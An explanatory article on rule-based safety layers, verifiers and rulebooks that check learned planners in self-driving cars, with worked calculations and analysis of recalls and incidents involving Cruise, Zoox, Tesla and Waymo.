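*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a layer, built at Toyota's Woven Planet and tested on the road. Suppose a car with this layer comes up behind a cyclist who is about to reach a parked van, and the learned planner proposes to overtake at once. The proposal lists positions, speeds and steering values at short intervals over the next few seconds.

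The layer checks whether the car can physically follow the path. Taking a curve with a radius of 20 metres at 12 metres a second, for example, requires a sideways acceleration of 7.2 metres per second squared, which is close to what tyres can deliver on a dry road. It also limits braking, acceleration and how abruptly either may change. Next it checks the path against traffic law, and rejects any path that runs a red light or a stop sign, takes another road user's right of way or leaves the drivable surface.

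The layer checks for collisions by placing the car's outline at each point on the path and comparing it with the forecast outlines of other road users at the same moment. If the cyclist is forecast to swing out around the van in three seconds, just as the car would be passing, the outlines overlap and the path fails. A path also fails if it leaves too little distance or time between the car and another road user.

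The layer then generates standard alternatives along the lane: keep the current speed, follow whoever is ahead at a distance, or stop hard. It runs the same checks on each and, among those that pass, picks the one closest to the learned path. Keeping the current speed also fails in this case. Following and stopping both pass, and following is closer to the overtake, so the car drops back behind the cyclist. The layer repeats the procedure with new sensor data a moment later, and an overtake may pass the checks once the cyclist is past the van.

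When every ordinary alternative fails, only an emergency manoeuvre is left. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of such manoeuvres, describes their goal as a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped safely on the shoulder. The hard part is finding, while driving, a path to the shoulder that stays safe the whole way. Braking in a straight line is much simpler, but it can leave the car in an unsafe place, as when Cruise's robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn.

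### Filters, selectors and parallel stacks

A filter changes the planner's output only as much as the rules require. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes one that returns the permitted command closest to the planner's. If the planner outputs gentle acceleration and the rules require braking at 2 metres per second squared or more, the filter brakes at exactly 2. It leaves permitted commands unchanged, so it doesn't interfere with good driving. But the closest permitted command may be a poor manoeuvre. For example, a filter that only slows the car during an overtake could leave it alongside the cyclist.

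A selector chooses among complete paths, so it avoids half-finished manoeuvres. SafetyNet's layer acts as a selector only when the learned path fails its checks. Other designs run several planners continuously and pick the best path that passes. A selector can choose only from the paths its planners propose, so it misses any good path that none of them proposed.

Both kinds of layer usually rely on the same perception system as the planner. If perception has missed the cyclist, the planner will drive through her position and the collision check will find nothing there. Two complete stacks running in parallel can catch such an error if each has its own perception. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally drives and a simpler, verified controller takes over when safety is threatened.

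*Savvy* (2024) points out that deciding when to switch is difficult because safety and performance conflict. If the car switches too readily, the cautious controller will drive for much of the trip, but if it switches late, that controller may take over in a situation it can't recover from. The Daruma design in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) makes switching less disruptive by continuously comparing several driving systems and moving to one it rates safer, so a disagreement doesn't have to end in a stop.

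Developers can also duplicate perception alone. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), several learned perception models vote and the system excludes any that deviates strongly from the others, while a simpler path without AI runs in parallel as a backup. This takes fewer resources than a second stack, but the single planner still needs a separate check to catch bad decisions.

### The safe following distance

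A collision check that uses forecasts will repeat their errors. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed rules that don't require a forecast. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It assumes a limit on how badly other road users may behave and requires the car to be safe up to that limit.

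When one car follows another in the same lane, the worst case is that the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. If the lead car is moving at speed u and decelerates at rate c, it travels another u²/(2c) before it stops.

The car behind needs a response time t before it brakes. In the worst case, it is speeding up at a rate a during that time, so it covers vt + ½at², where v is its speed at the start. Its speed is then v + at. If it brakes at b from there, it needs another (v + at)²/2b to stop. The gap has to make up the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

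d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2c

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Comparing the stopping distances is enough because the car behind is assumed to brake more gently than the lead car, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4. The lead car brakes at 8. The required distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

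If perception overstates the lead car's speed by 2 metres a second, the last term grows from 25 to 30.25 metres and the rule accepts a gap of 35.1 metres, more than 5 metres too short. In the worst case, the car behind would still be moving at about 6.5 metres a second when it hit the stationary lead car. If it had held its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it would have needed 35 metres and stopped just in time. The formula is correct in both cases, but its result is only as accurate as the speeds perception supplies. If perception misses the lead car altogether, the rule doesn't require any gap.

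Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. Their proof covers the driving decision. When the gap becomes too short, the car must start braking at rate b after the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that does this never rear-ends the car ahead, as long as the lead car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed with a theorem prover, a program for checking mathematical proofs, that no collisions occur in this part of the model.

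How cautiously the self-driving car drives depends largely on how hard it assumes the car ahead can brake. Without a limit on that braking, it would have to assume that any vehicle ahead could stop instantly, and the required distance would grow to 65.4 metres. That is more than three seconds of driving, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap. A low assumed value keeps traffic flowing, but the gap is too short if the driver ahead brakes harder than assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values. The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022, to which the chipmaker NVIDIA contributed.

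RSS also has rules for other situations, including cutting in, right of way and areas with limited visibility. The car can work out its limits for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest, so the calculation stays manageable on a busy road. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a collision and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if one of them steers into it.

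Such rules could help with some of the forecasting faults that companies have had to correct. A distance rule uses only measured positions and speeds, so it might have kept Waymo's cars away from the towed pickup in Phoenix if the software had recognised that part of the pickup was in their lane. A rule that checked the pickup's forecast position would have relied on the same wrong forecast.

### SafetyNet: 95 percent fewer collisions in simulation

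Vitelli and colleagues trained their planner to imitate human drivers, using 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. They tested it in simulation on another 80 hours, divided into 25-second scenes. The planner controlled the simulated car, so its mistakes affected the situations it faced next. Adding the rule layer reduced collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles.

The learned planner alone collided about once every 11 miles, so there were many mistakes for the layer to catch. Vitelli and colleagues found that the planner often cut corners and didn't account enough for the size of large vehicles such as buses. Hand-written checks catch such errors easily. A better planner would make fewer of them, and a larger share of its remaining collisions might come from errors the layer also misses, such as a wrong forecast. The 95% therefore can't be assumed to hold for newer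 planners.

The figure also depends on how the simulation worked. It counted coming within 5 centimetres of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road as a collision, so some of the collisions would have been near misses on a real street. Other road users kept to their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid the car. The results therefore leave out crashes in which a distracted driver hits the back of a braking robotaxi, which favours a layer that often slows the car.

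The number of collisions was probably small too. If the cars in the 80 hours of recordings averaged 15 mph, they covered 1,200 miles, so the planner alone had about 110 collisions and the combination had five or six. The improvement is much too large to be luck, but so few collisions give only a rough estimate of the combination's collision rate.

The layer made the car more hesitant. The simulated car was both well behind the human driver and much slower 277 times per 1,000 miles, up from 214. But uncomfortable braking fell from 313 events to 24, perhaps because the standard alternatives were smoother than the learned paths they replaced.

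Vitelli and colleagues compared planners trained on 5, 50, 150 and 300 hours of driving. Collisions fell only slowly with more training data alone, but with the rule layer they were close to zero at every size. They conclude that a company can safely deploy even an immature planner behind such a layer. The simulation supports this for the errors that the checks cover, but a poor planner would leave much of the driving to the standard alternatives, which can only hold a speed, follow the car ahead or stop.

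In the remaining collisions, the layer could let the car get into a position from which it had no good way out. In one, the layer allowed the learned planner to drive close to the line separating the car from oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and none of the alternatives left a comfortable distance. RSS prevents this for following distance by requiring a gap that always leaves enough room to brake. SafetyNet's layer had no similar rule for how close the car could drive to the line.

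Vitelli and colleagues also drove the system for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. The rule layer was in control for 7.9% of the driving time. The combined system could handle merging, pedestrians and parked cars, but the test couldn't confirm the 95% figure. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a drive of this length would involve fewer than one collision on average, and the safety drivers were there to prevent it.

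### Mosaic: two planners and a shared check

When SafetyNet's learned path failed, the car had only simple alternatives to fall back on. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) uses two full planners. One, PDM-Closed, follows hand-written rules. It considers 15 paths, combining five speeds with three positions in the lane, and proposes the best. The other is an extended version of FlowDrive, a learned network, that adds more varied manoeuvres and a step for selecting among them.

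At every time step, each of the two planners submits one path. A verifier projects all other road users forward at their current speed and direction, and rejects any path that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. A scorer rates the remaining paths for progress, comfort and time to a possible collision. It multiplies that rating by separate safety scores, so a path that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. If the verifier rejects both paths, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared.

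Le Large and colleagues tested the system on two simulation benchmarks. They used 1,118 scenes from nuPlan, which is based on recorded driving, and 80 from interPlan, which makes nuPlan scenes more unusual, for example by adding crashed cars or a pedestrian who steps into the road. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a serious safety violation reduces a scene's score to zero.

| Planner | nuPlan, other traffic repeats its recorded movements | nuPlan, other traffic reacts to the car | interPlan |
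|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive (learned only) | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive (extended) | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

To find out which part of the design helped, Le Large and colleagues removed parts of it and repeated the nuPlan test with reacting traffic. The car caused 40 collisions with both planners but no verifier, and 16 once the verifier was added. The original versions of PDM-Closed and the extended FlowDrive, which have weaker checks of their own, caused 25 each. When each ran alone behind Mosaic's stricter verifier, PDM-Closed caused 17 and the extended FlowDrive caused 15. The whole reduction in collisions therefore came from the verifier rather than from adding a second planner.

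The second planner usually gave the car an alternative to an emergency stop. At least one planner's path failed the check in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, so the car could use the other planner's path in about five of every six failures. Seventeen scenes scored zero, compared with 28 with PDM-Closed alone and 23 with FlowDrive alone behind the same verifier. Switching can lower the score when one planner is consistently better, because the scorer sometimes picks the worse one. Mosaic scored below its better planner in four of nuPlan's 14 scene types, by at most 2.4 points.

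On interPlan, Mosaic's clearest gain was in scenes with crashed cars in the road, where it scored 29.8 and both of its planners scored zero on their own. This is possible if the planners fail at different moments, because the car can use each one where it does well. But there were only ten such scenes, so the result could come from about three successful drives. In construction zones, Mosaic scored 17.85, no better than its planners, presumably because neither proposed a good path through the cones. This limit on selection matters because Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones in 2026.

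The benchmarks also have weaknesses. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions and judged ten unavoidable. Five of these scenes began in or just before a collision, and the other five recordings contained objects that weren't really there or that appeared and disappeared. They attribute two more collisions to the benchmark assigning fault to the wrong vehicle. The other four came from noisy perception data and the assumption that everyone keeps their speed and direction.

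That assumption can make the verifier very permissive. If two cars are ten metres apart and both are travelling at 20 metres a second, the verifier never predicts contact, whereas RSS would require 40.4 metres with the values used above. The verifier works in the benchmark partly because the planners already keep a reasonable distance. Le Large and colleagues say they deliberately kept it simple and that a stronger verifier would fit the same design.

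Mosaic's scorer also resembles nuPlan's own scoring, so part of its gain may come from choosing paths that score well on nuPlan. A replay of the human driver's actual driving scores 93.53 with recorded traffic, compared with Mosaic's 95.56. At scores this high, a two-point gap may only reflect how nuPlan weighs comfort and progress, so it doesn't show that Mosaic drives better than people.

Neither benchmark tests the whole stack, because the planners receive a list of objects instead of raw camera or lidar data. The tests therefore don't cover objects that the perception system misses, such as a chain. The collision count includes only collisions judged to be the car's fault, so it probably leaves out rear-end collisions after the car makes an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. Such stops were rare, but a test on real roads would also have to count what happens behind the car.

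### What companies disclose about their own layers

Waymo's checking layer, which it calls a "hard backstop", tests every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. In Axios, Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai justified the company's approach by noting that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". A learned checker could make similar mistakes unless fixed rules can override it, and Waymo hasn't made clear whether they can.

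It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the model it checks. Waymo wrote in 2025 that the model that generates the car's paths also produces signals for validating them. The same model supplies the explicit objects and road elements that make validation possible. If the layer relies on the model's output, an error in that output could affect both the path and the check. The layer may have a separate source of information, but Waymo hasn't described one.

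If the layer was active and included the law against passing a stopped school bus, it should have rejected the paths of the Waymo cars that broke that law. In the Austin violation of 12 January 2026, there would have been no reason to reject the path if the layer relied on the remote assistant's wrong answer. Waymo hasn't explained why the layer allowed any of these paths, and its posts don't give the layer's thresholds, how often it intervenes or what path it substitutes.

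NVIDIA sells hardware and software to other developers of self-driving cars. Its Halos safety system combines classical software with end-to-end models. The NVIDIA post on Halos for robotaxis describes the system's guardrails as rule-based and deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. They include automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane departure warning and blind spot monitoring. Driver assistance systems already use these functions, but there a person responds to the warnings. In a car without a driver, the software would have to turn a warning into a change of path, and NVIDIA doesn't explain how. It also gives no performance figures for the guardrails, and their performance would depend partly on the company that builds its robotaxis with them.

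BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system, calculates safety limits separately from each type of sensor and switches to a fallback path if the car violates two or more of them (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, 2025). A single faulty sensor therefore can't trigger the fallback. But in thick fog, radar may be the only sensor that still detects the car ahead, and violating its limit alone wouldn't trigger the fallback either. The system would then depend on its normal driving channel, which also considers limits based on all the sensors together.

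Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that braking whenever any one of three sensors triggers it makes unnecessary braking three times as likely. A majority vote can settle whether to brake, but it doesn't work well for choices with many possible answers, such as how far to steer. Mobileye addresses this with a design called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, in which a primary system drives, a guardian checks its plan, and a fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it.

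An unsafe result then requires at least two failures. Either the guardian accepts a bad plan from the primary system, or it rejects the primary system's plan, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback's plan is bad. If each of the three components fails once in 1,000 decisions, independently of the others, the combined system fails about three times in a million. The true rate could be much higher if the same smoke or unusual vehicle causes problems for all three.

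Mobileye has published more of its reasoning than the other companies, including the RSS formulas. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) discusses the average time between failures as a measure of whether a car is safe enough. *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, a trade-press summary of a related Mobileye paper, adds a second requirement, that the car must not take unreasonable risks and its developer must disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable ones. In May 2026, Mobileye announced on its *AV Safety* page that the testing organisation TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for Level 4. The certificate is useful evidence that the design is sound, but it doesn't measure how often the guardian rejects plans on the road or how often it should.

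A rule layer's intervention rate is hard to interpret on its own. SafetyNet's layer stepped in for 7.9% of the driving time, and a rate like that may mean the layer is compensating for a weak planner or interfering with a good one. If a layer almost never steps in, the planner may be excellent or the rules may be too lenient. To distinguish these explanations, a company would have to publish how often its layer intervenes, how many of those interventions were necessary, and how many collisions and traffic violations happened on paths the layer had accepted.

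## When rules conflict or act on a wrong reading

Engineers often add a rule because of one mistake, but the rule applies wherever its conditions hold, including in situations nobody anticipated. Suppose a robotaxi drifts over a double solid line, and an engineer writes a rule that forbids crossing one, in agreement with traffic law. Later, a refrigerator falls off a lorry just ahead of the car. The oncoming lane is empty, but the rule keeps the car in its lane, so the car hits the refrigerator.

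A new rule can also clash with an existing one, as Waymo's features for not blocking buses clashed with the need to wait for them. It can also act on a wrong reading of the scene, for example by making the car brake for a pedestrian who is only a reflection in a shop window. Ranking the rules in advance settles many of the clashes but doesn't prevent errors caused by wrong readings.

### Ranking the rules

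In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how the self-driving developer nuTonomy ranked its rules in what they call a rulebook. Each rule scores every possible outcome, with zero for compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. The planner never forbids an outcome, because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to choose one.

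The planner compares two paths on the highest-ranked rule first. If one path violates that rule less, the planner chooses it, however badly it does on lower-ranked rules. The planner looks at the next rule only if the two paths tie. With "no collision" ranked above "do not cross a double line", the car crosses the line to avoid the refrigerator.

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a double-parked van and can take one of three paths (the numbers are invented).

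| Path | No collision: speed at contact | Stay off the oncoming lane: time spent in it | Do not block traffic: time spent blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | no contact | 0 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 2 metres a second | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Pull out around the van | no contact | 4 seconds | 0 seconds |

If the rules rank in the order of the columns, squeezing past is ruled out first because it scrapes the van. Waiting and pulling out both avoid a collision, but only waiting keeps the car out of the oncoming lane, so the car waits. If engineers swap the last two rules, the car pulls out. It would squeeze past and scrape the van only if "no collision" ranked last.

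Censi and colleagues got a similar reversal when they planned paths around a stationary vehicle. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close. When clearance ranked higher, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

In another of their experiments, a car had to choose between two collisions. It was travelling at 9.5 metres a second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding others, it stayed in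 its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Engineers can't determine through testing whether a car should accept a harder crash to avoid being at fault. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations to set such priorities after a public debate.

### How a new rule changes old choices

Censi and colleagues call adding a rule "potentially destructive". In general, a new rule is sure to preserve every existing preference only if it ranks below all the other rules, and a new safety rule rarely belongs that low.

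Engineers could add "keep one metre from parked vehicles" just below "no collision" in the ranking that makes the robotaxi pull out around the van. If the car would pass the van at 80 centimetres, pulling out would then break a high-ranking rule and waiting wouldn't. The car would go back to waiting, even though the rules about oncoming lanes and blocked traffic were unchanged.

Under a strict ranking, even a small violation of a higher rule also outweighs any violation of a lower one. The 20 missing centimetres outweigh a minute of blocked traffic, and would outweigh an hour. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to give two rules the same rank and combine them as a weighted sum. Suppose one second in the oncoming lane counts as much as 20 seconds of blocking, so that pulling out counts as 80 seconds of blocking. The car then waits if it expects to be blocking traffic for 60 seconds, but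 pulls out if it expects to wait longer than 80. Somebody has to choose the weight of 20, and a poor weight is harder to notice than a poor ranking.

The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Fifteen rules form 105 pairs that could conflict, and 200 form 19,900. They propose sorting the 200 rules into a dozen ranked groups, which leaves only 66 pairs of groups to rank, but rules within the same group can still conflict.

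### Good priorities and a misread scene

The numbers in the table come from perception and prediction, so the top-ranked rule, like any collision check, can't protect a cyclist in the oncoming lane whom perception has missed. If the van is really the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, pulling out leaves the car beside the queue with no space to move back into. Waiting is safer in both cases. But if the software mistakes a parked van for a queueing one, the car may wait behind it for an hour, so no ranking of the rules suits every misreading.

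Zoox had to correct a similar problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 332 vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near junctions. The company found 62 cases between late August and early December 2025, about four a week. In some, the car could stop in front of oncoming traffic, though none led to a collision. The causes included mislabelled double-parked vehicles and badly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic.

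Swapping two priorities could not have corrected the labels. Zoox has not disclosed whether hand-written rules or learned components made its cars try to avoid blocking cross traffic, but those attempts show how a car that keeps one lane clear can end up in another. An update on 7 November addressed only some of the causes, and a second reached the whole fleet on 19 December.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

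A misreading did far more harm in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, but hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. These figures come from the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of Exponent's analysis.

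The routine that moved the car was meant to prevent another crash, which a car can cause by staying in a traffic lane after a minor bump. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

The software worked out where the impact was from the positions of tracked objects just before it. The pedestrian was lying in front of the car, mostly hidden from the lidar sensors used for this step, which could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact, which required the car to stop in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

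The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong response did not require it to move. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop.

After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed the response. This was a good precaution against uncertainty about what the car had hit, but it did not protect against an error in her position.

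A check that had nothing to do with pedestrians ended the dragging. One rear wheel was turning differently from the others, so the software registered a loss of driving ability and ordered a stop. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software had apparently worked as designed, in a situation the design didn't cover. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

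Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system to update the part that detects collisions. It wrote that an updated car would have remained stationary in this collision. Cruise had installed the update in its supervised test fleet and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to the road. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company had paused all its driverless cars two days later.

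The filing doesn't explain how the new version tells a side impact from a frontal one, so it is hard to judge whether the fix would work in collisions that aren't very similar to the original. Cruise estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would drive that far in 2.5 to 25 weeks.

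### Braking when there is no need

A rule that makes a car stop whenever anything looks dangerous can cause a collision if the car brakes too hard. Suppose a motorcycle is following a robotaxi 10 metres behind, both at 12 metres a second, and the rider needs a second to react before braking at 7 metres per second squared. If the robotaxi brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 9 metres, and the motorcycle hits it at almost 7 metres a second. Braking at 3 instead would keep the rider more than 7 metres behind throughout.

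A defect in 258 Zoox vehicles could make them brake too hard. Possible triggers include a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind or a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk (NHTSA, 2025). In one collision in April 2024, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcycle was trying to overtake. Zoox introduced an interim measure on 25 April, but three days later another motorcycle ran into the back of one of its test cars.

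NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and motorcyclists. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have reacted "over-cautiously" or wrongly expected a collision. It hasn't disclosed whether a hand-written rule or a learned component ordered the braking, but an emergency rule with too low a threshold would have the same effect. Zoox finished updating the fleet on 7 November 2024, and NHTSA closed the case in March 2025, partly because the company's data showed that the update had fixed the problem.

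Cruise disputed a similar conclusion about its own cars. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists eight collisions that may have been related to unexpected braking, but the company argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. Even if that is right, the danger also depends on whether anyone is close behind when a car brakes, and Cruise's defect concerned vehicles and cyclists that suddenly came up close behind.

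### Tesla's rolling stop, and the case for rules

Tesla designed its software to break a traffic law in some situations. Drivers in the United States must come to a complete stop at a stop sign, but many only slow to a crawl. From October 2020, a test version of Full Self-Driving could do the same at all-way stops, which are junctions where every road has a stop sign. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for rolling through a stop sign. The driver had to have enabled the function, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be good enough, and no road into the junction could have a speed limit above 30 mph. The software also had to have detected no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

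There is a reasonable argument for allowing the car to roll. At 5.6 mph, or 2.5 metres a second, a car that responds within half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in about two metres, and Tesla knew of no collisions. The weak point is that the conditions depend on detection. "No pedestrians detected" is also true when perception has missed a pedestrian, and the car can then roll on. A full stop gives perception more time to find her.

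The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla first met NHTSA about the function on 10 January 2022, decided on the recall ten days later, and planned to start disabling the function through an update in early February. It could act this fast because it could switch off the function that caused the behaviour. Regulators could read the conditions and object to them. Engineers could also have tested the function on its own. A program can try all 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no conditions in moments and check that only the correct one lets the car roll.

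A learned habit is harder to remove. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* promised that later versions would not contain the function either. Yet a year later, Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla was recalling 362,758 vehicles with the same test software, and that the examples of unsafe behaviour around junctions again included failing to stop completely. The cars may have learned this from human drivers, or sometimes missed the sign, but neither explanation points to a function that Tesla could disable.

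The Cruise collision is also an argument for a rule against speeding up while a pedestrian is in the car's lane. Before the other driver hit her, the pedestrian had walked across the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in it, because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone in time. But Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to reduce speed when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If a rule had held the car at 5.5 mph for the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, and the car had then accelerated as it did that evening, it would have been about 14 metres further back when she landed in its lane. It would have had roughly 20 metres to stop instead of six and a half, although six and a half would have been enough if it had braked at once.

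### What to check before adding a rule

Koopman proposes another rule for such cases. He argues that the robotaxi should not have moved again without approval from remote staff, since its software had tracked a pedestrian nearby and then lost her just before the impact. A broad version would be "after touching anything that isn't a vehicle, stay still until a remote agent has checked the cameras". Before adding it, engineers should find out how often it would trigger by running it on recorded drives and watching the video each time it does. If a fleet driving four million miles a week brushes against a branch or a cardboard box once every 20,000 miles, the rule will stop cars 200 times a week, which remote staff can easily handle. If faulty contact sensors trigger it once every 200 miles, it will stop about two cars a minute.

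Engineers should also test how the rule behaves when its inputs are wrong. If the car misses a contact, it drives on, as it would have without the rule, and if it registers a contact that never happened, it blocks a lane unnecessarily. Both errors are easier to accept than a pull-over that starts because the software has misjudged where a person is relative to the bumper.

Then they need to look for scenes where the rule conflicts with others. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing must get off the tracks, and that duty may have to rank above the rule, even though moving could injure someone under the car. A milder conflict arises when a car has stopped in front of a fire station.

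The rule also needs a condition for ending the wait. If the connection to the remote staff fails, as it might in a power cut, the car would wait indefinitely unless somebody can come to it. An ordinary wait may be short. In the San Francisco collision, Cruise's remote staff had live video and sound from the car within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

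## Testing a fix and judging whether it held

On 29 June 2026, Waymo finished installing new software meant to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones. That autumn, its cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 11 more times. A company can test a fix in several ways before and after it reaches the fleet, but each can miss something. Fixes for rare faults are the hardest to judge, because a few months may pass without an incident whether or not the fix worked.

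### From replay to release

Engineers usually begin by replaying recordings of the original events on the new software to check that the car now stays out of the closed lane. This test can rule out a fix, but it gives little evidence that one works, because the engineers built the fix around the same recordings.

Engineers then vary those scenes in simulation to find out whether the fix works beyond them. With six cone spacings, five speeds, four kinds of lighting and five arrangements of nearby traffic, one lane closure becomes 600 test scenes. A fix that depends on cones standing a certain distance apart will fail many of them. But the variants leave out whatever the engineers didn't think of, such as two flattened cones with a work truck parked beside the gap.

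Regression tests check what else the change has altered. Engineers run the old and new software on a large library of ordinary scenes and compare the results. For a construction-zone fix, they would look especially for open lanes that the new software treats as closed. Cones often stand along the shoulder of a freeway whose lanes are all open, and a car that brakes for them at 65 mph may be hit from behind. If the library holds 100,000 scenes and the new software drives differently in 1% of them, people have to judge 1,000 changes, and they may overlook a bad one. The tests also can't catch regressions in situations missing from the library. The release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses had presumably passed the company's regression tests.

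Driving a real car up to real cones on a closed course can expose problems that don't show up in a simulator, such as how a cone's reflective bands appear in lidar data at night. But each run takes time to set up, so testers can do only a few. A car that still enters the closed lane in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row.

Supervised driving adds real traffic and roadworks that nobody staged. But when the person at the wheel takes over, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next. A small test fleet may also encounter few closures.

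The company then sends the update to part of the driverless fleet first, to limit the harm if it contains a new fault. This staged release is likely to reveal frequent faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose 5% of a fleet that drives four million miles a week gets the update a week early. Those cars cover 200,000 miles in that week, so a fault that arises once per million miles has only an 18% chance of showing up before the rest of the fleet gets the update.

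After releasing a fix, engineers search new recordings for repeats of the error. If the search relies on the car's own perception, a car that fails to recognise a closed lane won't record that it entered one. Engineers can find these cases by comparing the cars' tracks with the road agency's schedule of planned closures. For unplanned closures, they depend on reports from police, road workers, passengers and people who film the cars.

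The June recall report that NHTSA published describes how Waymo's new software differs from the old. It gives the date the last car received the update, but no test results.

### Thirteen entries in the spring

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. The next day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

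On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes closed for construction. The Phoenix cars had driven past signs at a ramp, but these cars came from the next lane and drove between the cones. A measure that worked perfectly at ramps might therefore have done nothing here. Cones on a freeway can stand several car lengths apart, so a car can easily pass between them, and the closed lane beyond may be the emptiest part of the road.

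CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone with his fiancée that month. He saw construction signs, lights and distant police, and the car "sped up". It eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

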